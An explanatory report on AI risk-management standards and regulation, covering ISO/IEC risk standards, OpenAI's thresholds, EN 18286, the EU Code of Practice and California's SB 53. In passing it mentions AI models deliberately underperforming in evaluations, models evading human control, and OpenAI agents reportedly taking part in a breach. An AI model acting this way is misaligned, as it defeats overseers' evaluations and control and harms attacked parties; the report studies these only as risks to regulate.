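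**Scope.** Guide 51 calls for identifying the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer intends the model for students and researchers but can foresee that someone will ask it for help with a pathogen. ISO/IEC 23894 also recommends that the developer collect public information about comparable systems on the market.

**Criteria.** The developer must now decide how much risk it will accept. Under ISO/IEC 23894, it should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how to account for combinations of risks. IEC 31010 describes approaches such as ALARP, under which an organisation reduces a safety risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". None of these standards gives a figure for how much biological weapons risk is acceptable.

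Some industries have numerical risk limits. According to the 2026 study, under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits come from each industry's regulator, and frontier developers have no equivalent limits to adopt.

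During risk identification, the developer looks for ways its model could lead to harm, such as by helping a novice produce a known pathogen or an expert design a new one. The developer records these scenarios in a risk register, along with its assumptions and methods.

**Analysis.** In a test, novices complete 40% of a set of laboratory tasks with the model and 25% without it. This measures what the model can do, but risk under Guide 51 depends on the probability and severity of harm. The developer therefore also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. Because there is so little history to draw on, it might use expert elicitation, an IEC 31010 technique for obtaining estimates from specialists.

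Suppose the specialists put the yearly chance of a successful attack at 1 in 1,000 without the model and 1.5 in 1,000 with it, and expect an attack to kill 10,000 people on average. The model then adds five expected deaths a year, raising the total from 10 to 15. Real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and an exact figure such as five can make them look more certain than they are.

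To reduce risk, Guide 51 gives first priority to inherently safe design, then to guards and protective devices, and last to information for users. A developer could follow this order by removing dangerous material from the training data, then blocking suspicious requests, and finally displaying a warning. A warning can help a lawnmower owner avoid injury, but it won't stop someone who wants to cause harm. Suppose the data removal and the blocking together eliminate 80% of the added risk. The expected deaths added by the model would then fall from five a year to one.

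**Evaluation.** Under Guide 51, the developer compares the risk with its criteria before and after these measures. If it set its limit at two expected deaths a year, it can release the model. A rival that followed the same standards but set its limit at 0.5 would have to hold back an identical model or add safeguards.

### How OpenAI sets its own threshold

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and NIST's framework, but it sets its own thresholds. A model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological threats if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

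These tiers measure capability. OpenAI may release a model only if the risk that remains after safeguards is "acceptable", a term the framework does not quantify. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, adds safety margins, and treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. Whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment". This procedure is more cautious than a single pass mark on a test, but outsiders can't recalculate the result.

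### What the comparison of safety frameworks found

In 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta stage by stage with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices. They chose these five frameworks as among the most established. They largely set aside ISO/IEC 42001 because it governs how an organisation runs its processes in general.

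The largest gap was in linking thresholds to risk. The developers mostly described dangerous capabilities in words and rarely explained how likely a capability was to cause harm or how severe that harm would be. They also did not show that a given tier meant the same level of risk in different areas, so the fourth level for biological weapons might be far more or less dangerous than the fourth level for automated AI research. Few gave reasons for their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its levels on US biosafety rules for laboratories.

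Developers also tended to start from a fixed list of risks, whereas the standards call for a process that could identify new ones. Most frameworks either did not address whether the people in charge of safety would have enough resources or were vague about it. The comparison relies on published documents, so it may miss work that companies do internally.

The frameworks were also ahead of the standards in having channels for reporting serious incidents, early warning signs that trigger a deeper assessment, and stress tests by third parties. Some developers tested models with the extra software that users would probably attach to them. The general risk standards contain little of this, partly because committees wrote them for AI systems with a single, known purpose.

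The recommendations for future frontier AI standards combine the two approaches. A standard should require developers to justify their thresholds and tie them to severity and likelihood. It should also require them to state in advance which results would lead them to strengthen safeguards, withhold a release or stop development, and then to assess the remaining risk. Finally, it should define when outside experts must be involved. These requirements would make a developer's reasoning much easier to check, but the comparison doesn't propose a maximum level of risk either.

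### Why the gaps are hard to close

The 2026 study by Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, to find unresolved problems. It sorted them into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of what experts already agree on. It also named who should work on each problem but deliberately offered no solutions.

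They label five of the ten problems in the planning stage, where a developer sets its criteria, as conflicts with established practice and the other five as failures of implementation. They label none as a lack of scientific consensus. Other researchers might sort the problems differently, but this result counts against the idea that developers can set meaningful limits only once the science has settled.

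One of these planning problems is measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Developers choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If every company compares its new model with the latest one on the market, each can report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing. In the example above, ten successive models that each added one expected death a year would each stay under a limit of two. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 avoids this problem for its second tier, and a standard could require the same of all developers.

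At the analysis stage, tests may understate what a model can do if the testers have less computing power or weaker tools than later users, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results. IEC 31010 calls for independent review, but the standards give little guidance on how to make it independent. In early AI audits, the developer often chose and paid the assessor and defined the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Researchers disagree about how much access to a model an assessor needs.

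### The case for and against general standards

The word "evaluation" shows why shared terms are useful. In the ISO vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with the criteria for accepting it. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model. A contract that requires "evaluation before release" could therefore oblige a supplier to make a reasoned decision about risk, or only to test the model.

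General standards also give auditors requirements that the company under audit did not write. A developer can revise its own framework whenever it likes, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. A developer's own written criteria can also constrain it. If a developer sets a limit of two expected deaths and then releases a model that adds five, an auditor can identify the breach without judging what the limit should have been.

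Critics can answer that a company may produce policies, registers and justifications without changing a single release. The clean audits at Microsoft and AWS are weak evidence either way, because either excellent management or an easy standard could produce them. Certification also costs money, which burdens small firms more. The strongest argument against relying on these standards for frontier AI is that they set no limit on harm, so a developer with lax criteria can pass every audit, as Khan warned about OpenAI's blueprint.

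It is unclear whether SC 42 has any project on frontier models or catastrophic risk that might supply such a limit. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* confirms that the company takes part in the committee but mentions no such project. It also describes a new effort, the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessors. The ISO and IEC risk standards contain no threshold for catastrophic harm, so Appia would have to find one elsewhere or let each developer set its own.

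## EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act

EN 18286 is the European counterpart to ISO/IEC 42001 for companies that must comply with the AI Act. It describes a quality management system for "providers", the Act's term for those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. In October 2026 it became the first AI standard to carry the presumption of conformity. Frontier developers need the standard only if they also provide a high-risk AI system.

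### From request to citation

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, the date given in iTeh Standards' *M/593*. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the drafters were working towards requirements that could change. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request to reflect the final text of the Act and to set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later.

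That was hardly realistic. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together, as the European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

CEN and CENELEC adopted their exceptional measures in mid-October 2025, and the public enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. CEN-CENELEC had announced that AI drafts with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, but it is unclear whether EN 18286 did. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the close of a formal approval vote on 11 June 2026, which suggests that the members did vote, though a status code in an online standards shop is weak evidence.

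If a draft skips the vote, the Commission's review is the last check before a flaw pointed out during the enquiry gains legal effect.

Commission staff do this review for AI standards, although the Commission can hire outside consultants. Their checklist covers, for instance, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. It also says that requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. A management-system standard does not fit this criterion well, but Article 17 of the AI Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system.

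CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The citation came less than three and a half years after the first request and three months after adoption. The standard missed the 2025 deadline by more than ten months.

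### What a provider has to do

The October 2025 enquiry draft is the clearest public source on what the standard requires, although the published version may word or number its clauses differently. The draft defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas the general quality standard, ISO 9001, also counts customers' expectations.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act. Under clause 4 it identifies the legal requirements that apply and decides which of its AI systems the quality management system will cover. It then writes a strategy for complying with the Act's seven groups of essential requirements for high-risk systems:

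- risk management
- data and data governance
- technical documentation
- record-keeping
- transparency towards the businesses that use the system
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

For each group, the company can comply by using a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a "common specification" issued by the Commission, another standard, or its own technical solution.

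Under clauses 5 to 7, management adopts a quality policy, assigns responsibilities, sets measurable objectives and provides competent staff. Clause 8 covers design, testing, data and product documentation. Clause 9 covers the period after release, with requirements on suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. An incident can be serious without physical injury. If the ranking software unlawfully rejected older applicants, for example, the company might have to report a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Under clause 10, the company reviews how well these measures work and improves them.

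The provider sets its own quality objectives, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, but those objectives must ensure that the provider complies with the law. This requirement constrains the provider, though often imprecisely. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a quality manager cannot derive a specific error rate from that word by following a procedure.

### How the annex links clauses to the Act

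A harmonised standard needs an annex showing which of its clauses support which legal requirements. This annex is called Annex Z in the Commission's request and Annex ZA in the draft of EN 18286. The annex must also list any relevant requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all. If a definition in the standard differs from the Act's, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails.

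EN 18286 mainly targets Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. Some of these requirements correspond clearly to clauses of the draft: a strategy for regulatory compliance (clause 4.4), data management (clause 8.5), post-market monitoring (clause 9.4) and procedures for reporting serious incidents (clause 9.5). The Commission did not ask for a separate standard on technical documentation and wanted the quality management standard in particular to help cover the documentation duty.

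The request also stops a standard from claiming legal coverage of a requirement that it addresses only by referring to another document. EN 18286 can require a company to have a risk management system, but telling the company to follow a separate risk standard does not give it a presumption of conformity on risk management. EN 18286 treats risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity as things a company must organise, while the detailed requirements for each belong in other standards. This limit is easy to miss in descriptions of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which presents the views of the consumer organisation ANEC, says that EN 18286 addresses all four topics.

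### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it explained that the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different overall objectives. The Act, like Guide 51, defines risk in terms of harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's objectives.

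In the hiring example, a biased ranking tool might be very profitable if the rejected applicants never found out. A company that considered only its own objectives could rate the risk as small. The draft of EN 18286 counts interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm, so the company would have to treat the bias as a risk regardless of its effect on profits. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect people, which narrows the difference in practice. But a company could complete that assessment and still lack a system designed to meet each duty in the Act.

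The Commission's request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO and IEC texts if these are compatible with the Act's definitions and purpose. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that compares its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate alone gives it no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### What the presumption does

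Authorities can disprove compliance even when a manufacturer relies on cited standards, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ. The Commission therefore overstated the effect of these standards when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers relying on them are "automatically deemed compliant".

Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, inspects the hiring company. If the company follows EN 18286, the authority has to show that the company's quality management system falls short of Article 17. It could find that the company never really followed the standard, perhaps because nobody has ever used its written incident procedure, in which case the presumption has no basis. Or it could accept that the company followed every clause and produce evidence that the result still fails a requirement of the Act. This is much harder, because the authority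 has to argue that the standard itself is inadequate, at least for this company.

Disputes over compliance are even harder to settle when they concern fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, an article in Internet Policy Review, notes that before the AI Act the EU had never used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. An authority can check a toy by measuring the lead in its paint, but the draft of EN 18286 states that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. An authority and a company could therefore disagree about whether the company adequately managed the risk from a biased tool, even if they agreed on all the facts.

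The presumption covers only the requirements for which the Commission has cited a standard, so complying with EN 18286 does not show that the hiring software is accurate or secure against attack. It does not extend to other EU laws that apply to the same product, nor does it change how the Act classifies the product. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law-firm commentary, explains that some manufacturers had hoped to leave the high-risk class by applying harmonised standards and checking their products themselves. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 rule this out.

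The 2025 request leaves some doubt about whether a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which contains the duty to have a quality management system. Its summary of Article 40 of the Act mentions the presumption only for Articles 9 to 15. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can give the presumption for Article 17 too, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose, but a regulator or a competitor could still try to argue the opposite in court.

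A company can comply with the AI Act without following EN 18286, but it then bears the burden of proof, which probably matters more to a small firm than to one with a large legal department.

### Objecting to a cited standard

Under Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object if it believes a cited standard does not fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, keep it with restrictions or withdraw it. A restriction might remove the presumption of conformity for one weak clause and keep it for the rest of the standard.

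Companies and campaign groups cannot start this procedure, but they can comment during the public enquiry or try to persuade a government to object. The Commission also has to reconsider a standard it has already reviewed and approved, although the *James Elliott* judgment of 2016 obliges it to monitor the process in detail.

If a harmonised standard is missing or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications under Article 41, and these also carry a presumption of conformity (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write specifications in place of the delayed AI standards, but that it could issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

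### The missing standards and the postponement

EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. The other nine are risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) called the standard "one of the first building blocks" in a set that would include risk management, cybersecurity and logging. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the delayed texts by the last quarter of 2026. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so another long delay would probably force the Commission to extend it.

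The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228, the planned risk management standard, which was still a working draft when the enquiry opened. If those definitions change, JTC 21 will have to revise EN 18286 or let two standards in the same set define the same terms differently.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, with those for AI in regulated products following a year later. Under that schedule, providers would have had three weeks between the adoption of EN 18286 and their first deadline, and no presumption of conformity until October. Parliament and the member states postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the heavier than expected compliance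 burden both to delayed standards and to member states' lateness in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, so CEN and CENELEC are not solely responsible.

Duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Those for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. The dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing. In that case, providers would have to interpret the Act's general wording themselves.

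The postponement saves providers money, but people affected by high-risk systems must wait longer for protection because the standards are late. An applicant rejected by a biased tool in early 2027 cannot count on the protections that the Act would otherwise have required by then. The effect may outlast the delay. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies some reason to launch before those dates and avoid significant design changes.

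### What this means for a frontier developer

All ten areas of the request concern high-risk AI systems. If a frontier developer sells access to its model and a recruitment company builds a ranking tool on top of it under its own name, the recruitment company is the provider of the high-risk system and needs the quality management system. The developer needs one only if it launches a hiring tool or another high-risk product itself. Even then, it could limit the quality management system to that product, which might leave the teams that train its most capable models largely unaffected.

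EN 18286 could still affect the developer through contracts. Because the draft includes supply-chain requirements, the recruitment company may ask the developer for test results or advance warning of changes to the model. Its questions would mostly concern hiring, because the standardisation request ties the risks that standards must address to a system's intended purpose. A maker of recruitment software would therefore have little reason to test whether the underlying model can help someone produce a pathogen.

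The Act allows harmonised standards and common specifications for general-purpose models, but the Commission has not requested any such standards and relies on the Code of Practice for now. Its current request for other standards defines the "state of the art" as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. Much of the work on measuring loss of control is still experimental, so if a future request used the same terms, a standard for frontier models could satisfy it and still omit the most important tests.

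## The EU Code of Practice that stands in for frontier model standards

Article 40 of the AI Act provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but none exists yet. The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, about a year after the Act was published. That was far too soon for a European standard to be ready, which is probably why lawmakers allowed a substitute. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

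Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models. Article 55 adds safety and security duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. As the European Commission explains, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities this advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. ARI proposes a threshold of ten times that for the United States.

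Under Article 56, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code covers these duties. The Commission may also approve a code through a formal act that gives it "general validity" in the EU. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) reports that the Commission and the Board found the Code adequate, but does not mention such an act.

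### A code first and standards later

Drafting began in July 2024. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, who held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants and received over 1,600 written submissions. They published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The Commission then decided to see how the Code worked before asking for standards. Bertuzzi (2025) warned in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission does not seem to have requested model standards since. If it did so in January 2027 and the process took the average 6.1 years from request to citation, the standards would be cited in early 2033. If it took four years, the average the Commission now hopes to reach, they would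 be cited in January 2031.

### What the safety chapter fixes and what it leaves open

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. A provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, similar to the frontier AI framework California requires, and sends the AI Office a report on each model. Marta Ziosi, who led the two studies of risk standards and developers' practices, was a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups.

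**Risk identification.** The Code requires every provider to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or privacy. This combines a fixed list, which most developers already used, with the open-ended search the ISO standards call for.

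**Acceptance criteria.** For each of the four risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The provider decides where each tier lies, how large a safety margin to add and how much risk is acceptable. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Suppose a provider sets the threshold for its highest cyber tier at a model taking over a simulated company network in half of its attempts, and its new model succeeds in 30%. A rival with an identical model might set the threshold at 10% and have to add safeguards. Both would have to justify their thresholds to the AI Office, but the Code contains no figure for judging which is right.

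According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. But they can do this as late as two weeks before release, the deadline for confirming their Frameworks. They can also change a risk tier afterward if they explain the change and send the AI Office the updated Framework within five business days.

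The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, which addresses the largest gap that Ziosi and colleagues found in developers' own frameworks. However, the provider can express the estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so the AI Office may still struggle to compare providers.

Under the Code, testers evaluating a model must try at least as hard to bring out its dangerous abilities as people who might misuse it would, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, but it sets no score at which a model fails. The provider's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

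The Code comes closest to a performance limit in its rules on the security of model weights. Each provider sets its own security goal, but the goal must include protection against insiders and a defined outside attacker. The Code defines that attacker as a non-state group about as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A provider must protect against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack.

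The Code also lists specific controls, such as a register of every stored copy of the weights, encryption of at least 256 bits where appropriate, and a review of who has access at least every six months. A provider can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

The Code requires independent evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, to test the model before release. The evaluators may not depend on the provider financially or be under its control, but the provider chooses them. If the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

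A provider can also skip this step for a model that is as safe as an earlier "reference model". Any model released before the Code was published can serve as a reference if the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, even if no outsider has tested it.

After release, the provider must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Developers could sometimes veto publication in early AI audits, so this limit is an improvement.

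**Incident reporting.** The Code sets firm deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

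The reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026, so its report would have been due by 25 July, and the week before the discovery would not have counted. The commitment also does not require providers to tell the victim, whereas the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October include notifying affected parties.

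### What "state of the art" means

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". Best practice is what frontier providers accept as working best. The Code's definition sets a higher bar than the Commission's request for high-risk standards, under which accepted good practice is enough. A provider cannot defend an outdated test for loss of control by pointing out that all its competitors use it.

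The Code's wording is stricter about how a provider measures risk than about how much risk it accepts. The Framework, the evaluations, and the methods for modelling and estimating risk must be state of the art, while risk tiers and safeguards only have to be "appropriate". That can include best practice, although a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

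### The legal effect of following the Code

The Code offers less protection than the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited harmonised standard. It states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law-firm commentary, overstates the benefit by calling it a presumption. But the Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which should make the Commission's demands more predictable and reduce paperwork.

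*Article 55, EU AI Act* requires providers that follow neither a code nor a standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

If the Commission doubted the cyber tests of three providers with identical models, it would treat each provider differently depending on what it had followed. For a provider that had followed a cited standard, the Commission would need evidence that the tests fell short of the Act. For a provider that had signed the Code, it would begin by checking the tests against the Code, and could still find a breach of the Act. A provider that had done neither would first have to explain its method and convince the Commission that it was good enough.

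Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

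xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright provisions as overreach. For frontier safety, its position is therefore the same as that of a full signatory.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it was not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replies that the Code imposes no obligations. Meta is right that the Code is much more specific than the Act, which does not mention a €1 million budget for attackers, for example. But a provider can choose another method. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code knows even less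 about what the Commission will accept. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission announced stricter controls for providers that don't sign.

DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either. The Act's duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

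The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler represents providers in these proceedings. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release.

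Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed to TVN24 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The Commission sent guidance with its questions on how to carry out external evaluations, which suggests it did not think the Code's wording was enough.

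The Commission is also preparing to check providers' claims itself. It is building secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes a draft regulation that would set the terms on which the Commission can obtain source code and model weights for an evaluation. If the Commission can repeat a provider's tests, it will depend much less on the provider's report.

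*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider or found a breach of the safety duties so far. The hardest open question is whether it will reject a provider's risk tiers as too lax. Virkkunen told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, but this is a political statement that gives providers no threshold to apply.

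### Whether a code can do the work of a standard

The best argument for the Code is speed. It took a year to write, while EN 18286 took more than three years from the first request to citation. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, while a European standard can go up to five years between reviews.

However, even two years is slow for frontier models. The Code keeps up mainly because "state of the art" refers to whatever researchers can do at the time, so the required level of testing rises without an amendment. Its fixed numbers change only when the Code is amended. In 2025, the Code defined the outside attacker as the equivalent of ten professionals, and a year later about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a single attack. A criminal group with similar agents could soon surpass the defined attacker on a budget well below €1 million.

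Flexible wording makes it harder for a provider to know whether it complies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals only with how to interpret one commitment, which covers who within a company is responsible for risk. It came out almost three months after fines became possible. That commitment is among the more precise ones, since it describes an arrangement of duties that counts as compliance. Providers have less guidance on whether their cyber tests are at the forefront of research.

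The procedure is also open to criticism. National standards bodies can vote down a harmonised standard, whereas the thirteen experts who wrote the Code decided what to do with comments from more than a thousand people. The AI Office chose those experts, helped to judge whether their text was adequate, chairs the signatories' taskforce and now investigates the companies. A company that disagrees with the Office's reading of the Code has no separate standards committee to consult.

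A vote might not have produced a better text, and a presumption of conformity could do harm at this stage. If the present chapter conferred that presumption, a provider with lax risk tiers could claim its protection, and the Commission would have to prove the tiers inadequate without any agreed measure of acceptable risk. Under the Code, the Commission can question the tiers without first overcoming a presumption, so waiting is reasonable for risk tiers.

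The case for waiting is weaker for the other parts of the chapter, such as encryption, access controls and reporting deadlines, which don't depend on unsettled science. European committees already write security standards. The Commission could request a standard on the security of model weights now and leave the risk tiers in the Code until researchers and regulators know better where to set them.

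## California's duty to disclose how standards are used

California requires large frontier developers to publish a document much like the framework in the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI uses one public text for both. The Code also sets some minimum requirements, such as the kind of outside attacker a provider's security must withstand. California sets hardly any, but it can fine developers for breaking their own published rules.

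### What the clause says

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The other nine are:

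- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- mitigations
- decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
- incident response
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

The developer only has to describe its approach to standards. A developer that reports considering ISO/IEC 42001 and deciding against it has arguably complied with the clause. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore overstates the duty when it says that frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards. The Act doesn't name a standards body or define "industry-consensus best practices", so each developer chooses which standards and practices to consider.

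The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its standards clause and penalties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer that trains such a model must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

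### How a published promise becomes binding

A large developer violates the Act if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. This last requirement can give a voluntary standard legal force. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) call the commitments in a framework legally binding.

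Suppose a developer's framework promises that two people will approve every transfer of model weights, in line with its controls under ISO 27001, the main standard for information security. California does not require anyone to use ISO 27001 or to get two approvals for a transfer. But if an engineer copies the weights without both approvals, the developer has broken its framework, even if nobody steals anything. A rival that promised only "appropriate access controls informed by international standards" could allow the same transfer with little legal risk.

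The Act excuses a false statement by the first developer if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The California Legislature cut this maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas EU fines on model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that left its weights unencrypted for 200 days might have committed one violation or 200. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that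 private parties cannot sue for noncompliance, although a published framework could still serve as evidence in another civil suit.

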